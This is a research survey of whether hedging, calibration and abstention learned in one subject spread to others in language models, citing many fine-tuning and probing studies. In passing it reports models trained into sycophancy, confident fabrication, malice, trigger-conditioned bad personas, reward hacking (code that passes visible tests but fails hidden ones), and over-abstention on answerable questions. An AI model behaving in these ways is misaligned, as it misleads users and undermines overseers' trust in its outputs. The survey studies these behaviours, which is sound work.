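If a trait appears in 90% of answers in the training subject, the transform converts that rate to 1.28. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the value in other subjects is also 1.28, or 90%. With the same intercept and a slope of 0.5, the value is 0.64, or about 74%.

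The intercept also matters a lot. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a trait at 10% in the training subject would be at 26% elsewhere, which is implausible for a habit introduced by training. If the trait starts at 1% in both subjects, the intercept has to be −1.16 with the same slope, and a 90% rate in the training subject then gives only 30% elsewhere.

| Rate in training subject | Slope 1, intercept 0 | Slope 0.5, intercept 0 | Slope 0.5, intercept −1.16 |
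|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% | 50% |

For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models fairly well, accounting for at least 90% of the variation in every one of the 14 pairs in the main comparison. Models trained to be sycophantic in legal advice were sycophantic about finance, security and sports at nearly the same rate as in law, close to the 90%-to-90% case above. Unsafe advice spread less. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, for example, was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the researchers set up the judge.

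The lines also predicted the behavior of new models to some extent. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted them to four models and used them to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points for either trait. Some predictions were much worse. For predictions from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line was less accurate than guessing the fifth model's own average.

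The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Under the researchers' own instructions, 25% of more than half a million answers about medicine and home repairs counted as unsafe, compared with 4% under a stricter standard from earlier work. The relation between subjects remained similar, so it is probably more reliable than any particular rate.

The researchers suggest that sycophancy spread so completely because it generalizes more easily. The wording of the questions may also have helped. The legal and medical examples they print both begin with a named user stating a belief, and the sycophancy questions for every subject come from the same earlier study. A model could have learned to agree with anyone who writes "I'm David, and I believe", whatever comes next. By contrast, a language model wrote new questions for most of the subjects used to test unsafe advice. If the shared wording is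 part of the explanation, sycophancy might spread less when users phrase things differently.

### Training only some of the layers

The five models each process text through a stack of 28 to 64 layers. In further runs, the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

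A slope alone doesn't show how many unsafe answers this prevents, because the intercept can change too. The researchers therefore matched runs in which the trait was about equally common in the training subject. Where it appeared in at least half of the answers on that subject, training the last layers lowered its typical rate in other subjects by 28 percentage points. Across all the matched runs, the typical difference was only 2 points, probably because many of the models had hardly learned the trait.

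More familiar ways of restraining training had little effect on the slope. Low-rank fine-tuning, which limits how the weights can change, and weight decay, which keeps them small, shifted it by at most 0.13. They reduced spread mainly by making the model learn the trait less well.

A developer who trains hedging usually wants it to spread, so they might reverse the advice by not training only the last layers, and perhaps by favouring the early ones. In OLMo 3, training the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 1.15 towards extreme sports, while training the whole model gave 0.82. But the choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy, and no one knows whether hedging is more like sycophancy or the trait trained on medical advice.

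The reason for the layer effect isn't clear either. When the researchers added an unsafe direction to the model's internal activity instead of training it, the middle layers responded most strongly, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth. These results don't seem to fit the explanation that training spreads furthest from the layers where the trait is easiest to trigger.

### Traits closer to hedging

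In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models to be malicious, to defer excessively to users, or to make things up confidently, which is roughly the opposite of hedging. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers or car maintenance in the chosen character. They then trained on the answers about one subject and tested on the others.

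All three characters appeared outside the training subject, but fabrication and deference were much stronger there than malice. This result fits the finding that sycophancy spreads further than unsafe advice, and it suggests that a tone of certainty learned on health questions can affect answers about cars. However, the scores don't separate tone from content, and a model that invents a repair procedure without hedging has changed in both.

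The same study shows that a model's manner can change while its knowledge stays mostly the same. Training on malicious data barely changed scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, though training on advice that was simply wrong lowered them. If hedging behaves similarly, a model could learn to hedge while its accuracy and the pattern of its mistakes stay much the same. The hedges would then help readers only if training had taught the model to hedge where it tends to be wrong.

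*Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) comes closer to testing how a model handles uncertainty. Gerard, Chang and Volkova gave models the outlook of an online community by prompting them or fine-tuning them on its posts. The communities included Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and American conservatives and liberals. After the Bucha massacre, for instance, Russian bloggers tended to dispute reports or offer other causes, while Ukrainian bloggers more often suspended judgement or asked for evidence.

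The researchers then suppressed the parts of each model that carried knowledge of an event and asked about it in vague terms. The models still responded much as their communities had. They were also fairly consistent across five answers to the same prompt. Their entropy, which measures how much the type of response varied, was less than 0.7 bits, compared with more than 1.2 bits for the controls. A model's way of responding to uncertain news therefore doesn't depend on remembering how people reacted to that particular news.

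This result gives some support to the idea that a manner generalizes, but the experiment tested missing facts within a familiar topic, not a new topic. Prompts alone produced the effect, so it isn't specific to training. The stability is also a drawback for hedging, because a model whose caution depended on its knowledge should suspend judgement more often when the facts are missing. These models gave roughly the same mix of responses with or without the facts, which looks more like uniform hedging than conditional hedging.

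### What keeps a manner in one place

A manner can also stay limited to the circumstances in which the model learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* using system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a user's message. They propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences all its other personas. Training that changes the default should therefore have broad effects, while training under an unusual prompt should have more local ones.

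To test this, they trained two small models on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts, one model for each combination, for 120 in all. The behaviours were sycophancy, shorter reasoning, mentioning goblins, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. For each model, they calculated how narrowly the behaviour had spread:

$$\text{narrowness} = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \text{average } B_{\text{other prompts}}$$

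where *B* is how strongly the behaviour appears. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 20% under others has a narrowness of 70 points.

Before training, the researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more narrowly behaviour learned under that prompt later spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread broadly.

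One experiment gives some evidence that this distance contributes to the narrowness of the sycophancy. The researchers first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The narrowness fell from 26 points to 6. But it also fell, to between 11 and 14 points, when they first trained the model to respond under the playful prompt as an unrelated persona, such as an angel or an amnesiac. Closeness to the default may matter, but some of the effect seems to come from the extra training itself.

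These experiments vary the prompt and not the subject, but they suggest a precaution for training a model to hedge. If every training example begins with "You are a cautious medical assistant", the model may hedge only with that prompt, so it would be better to train with the ordinary prompt that users will have.

Counterexamples in the training data can also limit when a model shows a manner. In Su and colleagues' data, 500 examples had a trigger word followed by an answer in a bad character, and another 500 had no trigger and a normal answer. After training, the trait appeared strongly with the trigger and stayed near its original level without it. The normal examples helped the model learn when to show the trait, which the 2,000 imaginary medical examples did not.

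The subject of a prompt can also trigger a trained style. In a LessWrong post, *do capabilities generalize across propensities*, the experimenter trained a model on two tasks at once, with opposite styles. The model might hedge on recent news and sound confident on a table-lookup puzzle, or answer one task in bold and the other in plain text. When the experimenter then told it to swap styles, in some cases it stopped following these instructions altogether and kept the style it had learned for each task.

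On the simpler tasks, this was clearest for bold and plain text, and the model still followed instructions to hedge or sound confident more than half the time. The post was about whether accuracy survives a change of style, so it doesn't report how hedging spread to a third task. But the lesson probably applies to ordinary training data, where a mixture of medical answers full of caveats and flat answers to arithmetic would teach a model to hedge on medicine specifically. Preference training made one model more sycophantic on physics prompts but changed it little elsewhere, which shows that realistic data can have local effects of this kind.

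### A direction for hedged wording

Broad spread would be easier to explain if a model used the same internal machinery for hedging in every subject. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found signs of such shared machinery in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for questions the model answered with heavy hedging, and separately for questions it answered confidently. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction **r** at each layer, much as Bhalla and colleagues had used a difference between averages for overconfidence.

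They then changed the activations while the model was writing:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,\mathbf{r}$$

where *h* is the list of activations and *a* is the strength of the push. A positive *a* made the answers more hedged and a negative one made them more assertive. The directions from three sets of trivia questions were very similar, particularly from the middle layers onwards, and a direction taken from TriviaQA also controlled hedging on the other two sets.

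To see whether hedged wording follows actual uncertainty, Ji and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy. This involves sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how spread out the groups are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*. For the imaginary museum that a model dates to 1961 six times, 1959 three times and 1964 once, *H* is about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers agreed, it would be zero.

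The correlation between hedged wording and semantic entropy was moderate at best. The researchers then adjusted the strength of the push for each question, so that the wording would better match the entropy:

| Correlation of hedging with semantic entropy | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
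| Mistral 7B, before | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The figure of 0.05 probably makes Llama look worse than it was. Llama declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, and when a model refuses consistently, its wording is very uncertain but its semantic entropy is low. The researchers point out that this isn't a real mismatch.

Adjusting the push reduced Llama's confident wrong answers from 32% to 22% on average, partly because Llama answered less often. The share of questions it declined to answer rose from 19% to 28%, and correct answers fell by 2 percentage points.

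Other work also suggests that models express confidence somewhat separately from how they assess the facts. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence ratings to a small set of internal components that were insensitive to whether the answer was correct. Changing only the ten most important components made the ratings much better calibrated.

Semantic entropy is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, however. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small model produces the same wrong answer each time it is sampled on a mathematics question, although its activations lie near a direction associated with uncertainty. Some hedges that seem unjustified when judged by semantic entropy might therefore reflect uncertainty that doesn't show up in the samples.

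Shifting a model's activations along the shared direction would be an easy way for fine-tuning to make it hedge more on every subject. But a constant shift would increase hedging whether the model's confidence in an answer was high or low. Ji and colleagues tested only short trivia questions and didn't show that fine-tuning on hedged examples uses this direction. Researchers could test this by training a model on hedged medical answers and checking whether its activations shift the same way on legal and mathematical questions.

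### Abstention learned from one problem

Abstention resembles conditional hedging more than sycophancy does, because a model should abstain only when information it needs is missing. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) spread abstention very widely with a single example, a problem that asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the starting rate.

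They used two copies of the same model. The teacher copy had an instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain, while the student had no instruction. The student wrote 32 attempts at the problem, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{student}_t \,\|\, \text{teacher}_t\big)$$

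Here *T* is the number of tokens in an attempt, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers made ten small updates this way without giving the model a correct answer.

They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 744 questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science:

| Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Before | With the instruction | After training on one problem |
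|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54% | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 75% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 79% | 86% |

When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained the 4B model on the complete problem, it handled only 46% of the unanswerable questions correctly, about the same as before training. The missing information was evidently what mattered. Five training prompts about incomplete rules, decisions and diagnoses, with no mathematics, gave an average of 77%.

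The model seems to have already been able to detect unanswerable questions, and training mostly taught it to act on this. Before training, the 4B model noted the gap in its written reasoning on nearly four fifths of the unanswerable questions, but in 43% of those cases it invented an answer anyway. Training reduced this to under 5%. A simple classifier using the model's activations could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training.

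This is the best evidence that a conditional manner can spread, since the behaviour appeared in new subjects in response to its proper cue. But a missing premise is visible in the question, whereas partial knowledge of a date shows only in the model's internal activity. The method also had a small drawback, in that the 4B model began declining 3% of the answerable questions, up from none. Longer training made this worse on difficult science questions, where a lack of knowledge can look like information missing from the question.

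Other training has spread abstention badly. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on passages about changing facts, with questions such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The right response is "No Answer" because she was unmarried then. They then tested the models on common-sense questions (HellaSwag), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (SQuAD). In each cell below, the first number counts correct abstentions and the second counts answerable questions that the model wrongly declined:

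| | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions in the test | 240 | about 240 | 1,531 |
| 7B model, before | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 | 193 / 19 |
| 7B model, after fine-tuning | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 | 1,062 / 330 |
| 1.5B model, before | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 | 1,266 / 1,047 |
| 1.5B model, after reinforcement learning | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 11 / 4 |

Fine-tuning helped the 7B model a lot on SQuAD, which also supplies a passage to read, but much less on the other tests. Reinforcement learning almost stopped the 1.5B model from abstaining on any test. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention generalizes poorly, but the 1.5B model's habit of always answering did spread. Only 12% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so answering usually earned a reward. When the researchers raised that share to half, the model ended up always abstaining.

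The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Li and Gu used newer reasoning models and trained them towards their own response to an instruction, while Zhou and colleagues rewarded correct final answers. Still, the results suggest that a fixed tendency, such as always answering, can spread to other subjects even when the ability to distinguish between cases doesn't.

### Would hedging spread too?

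The most direct evidence on hedging covers only closely related questions. After training on one set of trivia questions, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning worked almost as well on two others. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, preference training raised the share of an image model's responses that contained a hedge from 79% to 98% on one test, from 77% to 100% on a second, and from 11% to 55% on a third. All three tests involved images, so they don't show what the model would do with a legal question.

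A general increase in hedging would probably spread well beyond the training subject, because hedging phrases suit almost any topic, small changes in data can alter a model's tone, and models seem to control hedging on different trivia sets through similar internal directions. Developers have usually trained models against unsafe advice, which could limit its spread, so hedging may spread more like sycophancy, but this is a guess. The difference between sycophancy and unsafe advice shows that an untested trait's slope could fall almost anywhere in this range.

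There is also good reason to expect less spread, because fields have their own conventions and a model may copy them. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese, in which officials often call themselves foolish and ignorant before giving a detailed answer. The model used markers of uncertainty at a rate of 8.3% on familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, where it had less reason to be confident. The comparison rests on seven snapshots of one training run, so the researchers call it suggestive. Still, a model that learned to hedge from medical writing could likewise hedge more on questions that resemble its training examples than on those it knows least about.

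Mukherjee and colleagues' method would be a good way to settle whether trained hedging spreads to other subjects. Researchers could train models to hedge on medicine to different degrees, count hedges in several other subjects, and fit a line for each subject. They would need separate lines for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, because a single rate can hide the most important failure, which is hedging that no longer tracks confidence. Suppose half of a model's medical answers are low-confidence, and it hedges 80% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 45%. If it then hedges 45% of both kinds in law, the overall rate is the same and the trait appears to have spread perfectly, but a reader can no longer use the hedges to decide which legal answers to check.

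## Whether calibration carries over to new subjects and question types

Researchers have tested whether a model's confidence stays reliable in new subjects much more than whether its hedging spreads. The confidence tests mostly use models that state their confidence as a number, or small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When researchers fine-tune a whole model, its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones often partly survives a change of subject, but its calibration is easier to lose.

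### From trivia and mathematics to medicine and law

The most useful experiment is in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. As in Uncertainty Distillation, they based the confidence in their training examples on agreement among sampled answers (ten per question), corrected with an answer key.

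They then tested the models on new questions from those datasets and on three datasets that they had left out of training. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MetaMedQA presents clinical cases, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning, for instance whether a case supports a given statement. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on all three training datasets together:

| Test | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
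|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (trained on) | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| GSM8K (trained on) | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trained on) | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| LegalBench (new) | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

Discrimination improved on all three new datasets, but the gains were less than a third as large as on the familiar ones. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so these differences come from changes in their stated confidence.

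The large drops in ECE in the top three rows partly result from how the researchers chose the questions. To get a more even spread of confidence, they discarded many questions on which all ten samples agreed. The remaining questions were much harder, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 46% to 23%. The untrained model nearly always stated a confidence between 0.85 and 0.95, which produces a large ECE on questions it mostly gets wrong.

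The same choice may explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA while discrimination got better, though this is a guess. That benchmark's questions have only two options, so a random answer is right half the time, and a level of confidence learned on much harder questions could easily be too low.

Medicine and law weren't completely new to the models either, because MMLU-Pro has questions on health and law. The experiment is therefore better evidence of transfer to new question types than to new subjects. The AUROC of 0.63 on legal questions is also not far above chance.

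### Rating one answer and choosing between two

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Suppose a model has a single internal level of confidence *u* for each question. It could use *u* for both tasks:

$$\text{stated confidence} = g(u), \qquad \text{choose question 1 if } u_1 > u_2$$

where *g* is any increasing function. Training that improved *u* on one task should then help with the other.

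To test this, the researchers trained separate versions of GPT-4.1-mini on ratings, on choices and on both. The last three rows of the table show how often the model chose the question on which its sampled answers agreed more.

| | Before | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating AUROC, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Rating AUROC, medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
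| Rating AUROC, law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Rating ECE, TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rating ECE, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Rating ECE, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Choices, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Choices, medicine | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Choices, law | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Training on ratings didn't improve the choices, and training on choices didn't improve the ratings overall. The second result is partly to be expected, because training on choices includes no numbers from which the model could learn what ratings to give. But AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings, didn't improve either. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines rather than drawing on one shared sense of uncertainty.

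The order of the steps may be one reason. The model rates its confidence after writing an answer, but it chooses between two questions before answering either. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence stated before and after answering and found the biggest difference in mathematics, where the average AUROC for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.61 before answering and 0.77 after. So learning to assess a finished answer might not help a model much with a question it hasn't attempted. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

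The separation may also be less complete than it looks. The researchers scored the choices a second way, by whether the model chose the question it got right. On that measure, training on ratings raised the medical score from 0.66 to 0.74 and the legal score from 0.70 to 0.74, although they report no overall change.

Training on both tasks gave the best ratings on the new datasets, with AUROC 0.03 higher and ECE 0.04 lower on average than after training on ratings alone. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the mixture leads the model to form a partly shared representation of uncertainty. But the jointly trained model presumably also saw about twice as many examples, which could explain some of the gain. Llama's ratings improved by a similar amount, but its choices were worse than after training on choices alone (0.66 against 0.69). Calibration on TruthfulQA was still worse than before any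 training.

### A thousand graded answers

Much of the optimism about transfer comes from a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They had small Llama 2 and Mistral models answer questions from 16 benchmarks, graded the answers, and fine-tuned a copy of each model to predict the grades. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 20,000.

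Although the training data contained almost no social science, the resulting estimates were about as good there as in other fields. They also carried over between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, though less easily from multiple choice to open-ended. On questions with no known answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than untrained ones did. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing its weights, did not carry over from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

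A model could predict its grades just by learning which topics it tends to get wrong. To check for this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn to predict the grades only from the questions. A model trained this way still did about as well as a probe trained on the real data, but clearly worse than a model fine-tuned on the real answers. A good part of the skill therefore seems to come from recognising difficult topics, which is the part least likely to help in a subject the model hasn't seen.

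Mistral 7B was also better at predicting Llama 2 7B's mistakes than Llama itself was. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) confirmed with much larger models, in *Generalized Correctness Models*, that a model has little or no advantage in predicting its own mistakes. When they hid the answers, so that neither model could benefit from knowing more, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B were about equally good at predicting which questions either of them would get right. These methods probably teach something closer to general knowledge of which questions are difficult for language models than to introspection.

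Xiao and colleagues also found an important limit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the graded MMLU answers of eight models and tested it on TriviaQA:

| Tested on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, then corrected with 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.896 | 0.031 |

Discrimination transferred perfectly, but the calibration error was more than four times as large. A correction fitted to roughly 700 graded TriviaQA answers removed most of the difference. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a modest number of examples can teach a general skill has held up, but a developer who wants accurate probabilities in a new subject probably also needs some graded answers from it.

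Several newer studies support the first half of this. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) used separate topics for its training and test questions, and reports that fine-tuning substantially improved stated confidence in all ten models. In *CALIBER* (2026), training on mathematics improved calibration on science and trivia questions.

Probes have a more mixed record. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal and found that probes clearly lost discrimination on new datasets, and lost more when the question type also changed. The raw activations that worked best on familiar questions lost much of their advantage. Simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, transferred better. In programming, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that probes usually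 transferred with some loss, though one model's probes lost almost nothing.

### Running out of hard questions

All of these methods need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Strong models get most of the available questions right, and new ones are expensive. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) put the cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at around $120,000. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. If a model answers every training question correctly, a probe can get a perfect training score by always predicting "right", without learning to recognize uncertainty.

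Hager and colleagues' solution was to make easy questions hard by temporarily damaging the model. One method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of its attention layers. The other, unlearning, reverses ordinary training on a set of easy science questions to lower the model's confidence on them. The researchers trained a probe on the damaged copy's activations, then used it on the original model, so the model's accuracy didn't change. They had no hard questions to test on, so they chose the amount of damage that made the probe's predictions vary most on easy ones.

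They tested this on three models that got over 90% of the training questions right. The table shows the dropout results for probes that read the finished answer. The last column is *p*(1 − *p*), the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the model's true accuracy, *p*.

| Model and test | Brier, ordinary → dropout | AUROC | ECE | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 0.49 → 0.23 | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 0.19 |
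| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 0.42 → 0.22 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.46 → 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 0.40 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved in all six cases, often by a lot, but discrimination fell in five. In four cases the probe still did worse than the constant forecast, which gives every answer the same confidence and so can't identify the doubtful ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because the constant forecast uses the model's accuracy in the new subject, which nobody knows in advance. But it shows that these probes are still far from informative.

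Dropout seems mainly to lower the probe's confidence. On an easy science test that Phi-4 answered with 98% accuracy, dropout raised the ECE of the same kind of probe from 0.008 to 0.18. Unlearning did less harm on easy questions, but it required more computation and usually helped less on hard ones. Hager and colleagues compare the method to correcting confidence after the fact, with the advantage that it needs no hard questions. It is a sensible partial solution when there are no questions left that the model finds hard, but someone still has to check whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

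### Three reasons transfer can fail

The same calibration error can have quite different causes. Suppose the imaginary Model B moves to a new subject and labels 50 answers "90%" and 50 answers "40%". It gets 40 right in total, but they could be distributed in two ways:

| | "90%" answers right | "40%" answers right | ECE | AUROC | ECE after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels too high | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 |
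| Labels uninformative | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the first case, relabelling the groups "60%" and "20%" gives readers accurate and useful information. In the second, both groups are relabelled "40%", which makes B the same as Model A. ECE is the same in both cases, both before and after the correction.

**A model may have only a weak internal signal of whether it is right in a new subject.** *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict a model's success from the question alone, and they did poorly on GSM8K, possibly because a model can't tell whether it will make a mistake in a calculation it hasn't started. The signal's strength also varies among factual subjects. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), confidence was least informative on science and technology questions for all four models tested on trivia.

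To identify this cause, researchers need to train a new probe on graded answers from the new subject and measure its AUROC there. If even that is close to 0.5, no choice of words will help much, although a better probe might still find a signal. Testing an old probe isn't enough, because it can fail even when the signal is there. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), a probe trained on SWAG, a sentence-completion test, had an AUROC of 0.52 on RACE, a reading test. That is barely better than chance, yet a probe trained on RACE itself reached 0.75. The SWAG probe still had the better ECE, 0.014 against 0.081. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes for correctness were specific to the task.

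A single benchmark may not be enough to show in which subjects a particular model's confidence is less reliable. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) analysed 33 models on MMLU and found that, across the group, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied subjects. But a single model's pattern across subjects on half the questions barely predicted its pattern on the other half, with a typical correlation of 0.16.

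**The model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but its values are miscalibrated.** In the clearest example, Xiao and colleagues' result on TriviaQA, the AUROC was already high and a small correction fixed the ECE. Steyvers and colleagues produced the same problem deliberately by training a model on raw agreement without converting it into accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was about the same as with the conversion (0.65 against 0.68), but its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.05. Researchers can test for this problem by fitting an increasing curve to a few hundred graded answers from the new subject and checking whether ECE falls on the rest. The curve can correct the confidence values, but it can't improve the AUROC.

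Sometimes the wording also loses information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for the confidence that four models stated, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated estimates of their confidence on the same task. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason: in the models' activations, the direction that tracked accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that controlled stated confidence. Assigning new probabilities to the hedges can't recover the lost information, because the model attaches the same hedge to answers that it could tell apart internally. Researchers can detect the loss by comparing the AUROC of the hedges with that of a newly trained probe on the same answers.

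**The new task needs a different judgement.** A model may rate its answers in a subject accurately but do badly at another task in the same subject, as with the paired questions. Keeping the questions fixed and changing only the task tests for this. If a model rates its answers accurately, but its choices between pairs of those questions often contradict its ratings, the subject isn't the problem.

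*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) similarly found that some of the internal activity for detecting an error was shared between trivia and a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the activity for judging whether the model could correct the error was not shared. This makes sense, since noticing that a date looks wrong takes less knowledge than supplying the right one.

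Hedging and abstaining might differ in the same way. A model that has learned to attach sensible confidence to its answers still has to decide when that confidence is too low to answer. Steyvers and colleagues list abstention among the tasks researchers have yet to test.

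## What training on legal text does to hedging and abstention

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether confidence learned on other subjects carries over to legal reasoning. Developers also train models on legal text, which can change how readily a model commits to an answer. Mistakes in legal work can have serious consequences. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support.

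Researchers have mostly measured whether a model answers or abstains. No published study seems to have counted hedges before and after legal training, which would be harder than it sounds.

### When "may" expresses no doubt

"May" is a common hedge in most writing, but in legal writing it often grants permission, while "shall" imposes a duty. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, had annotators mark the words that create rights and duties in about 7,000 sentences from 23 leases. In "Landlord may continue this Lease in effect after Tenant's abandonment", the landlord has a choice. In "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord", the tenant has a duty and the landlord has a right to the rent. "Shall" made up 44.6% of everything the annotators marked.

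Statutes also contain many qualifications that have nothing to do with doubt. A South Korean fire-safety decree, which Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, use as an example, defines a "windowless floor" as one whose openings add up to no more than a thirtieth of its area. To count, an opening "shall be of such a size" that a circle at least 50 centimetres across can pass through it. "Shall", "can" and "at least" all set the limits of the rule, and the rule is completely definite. (A floor with a few small windows can therefore be legally windowless.)

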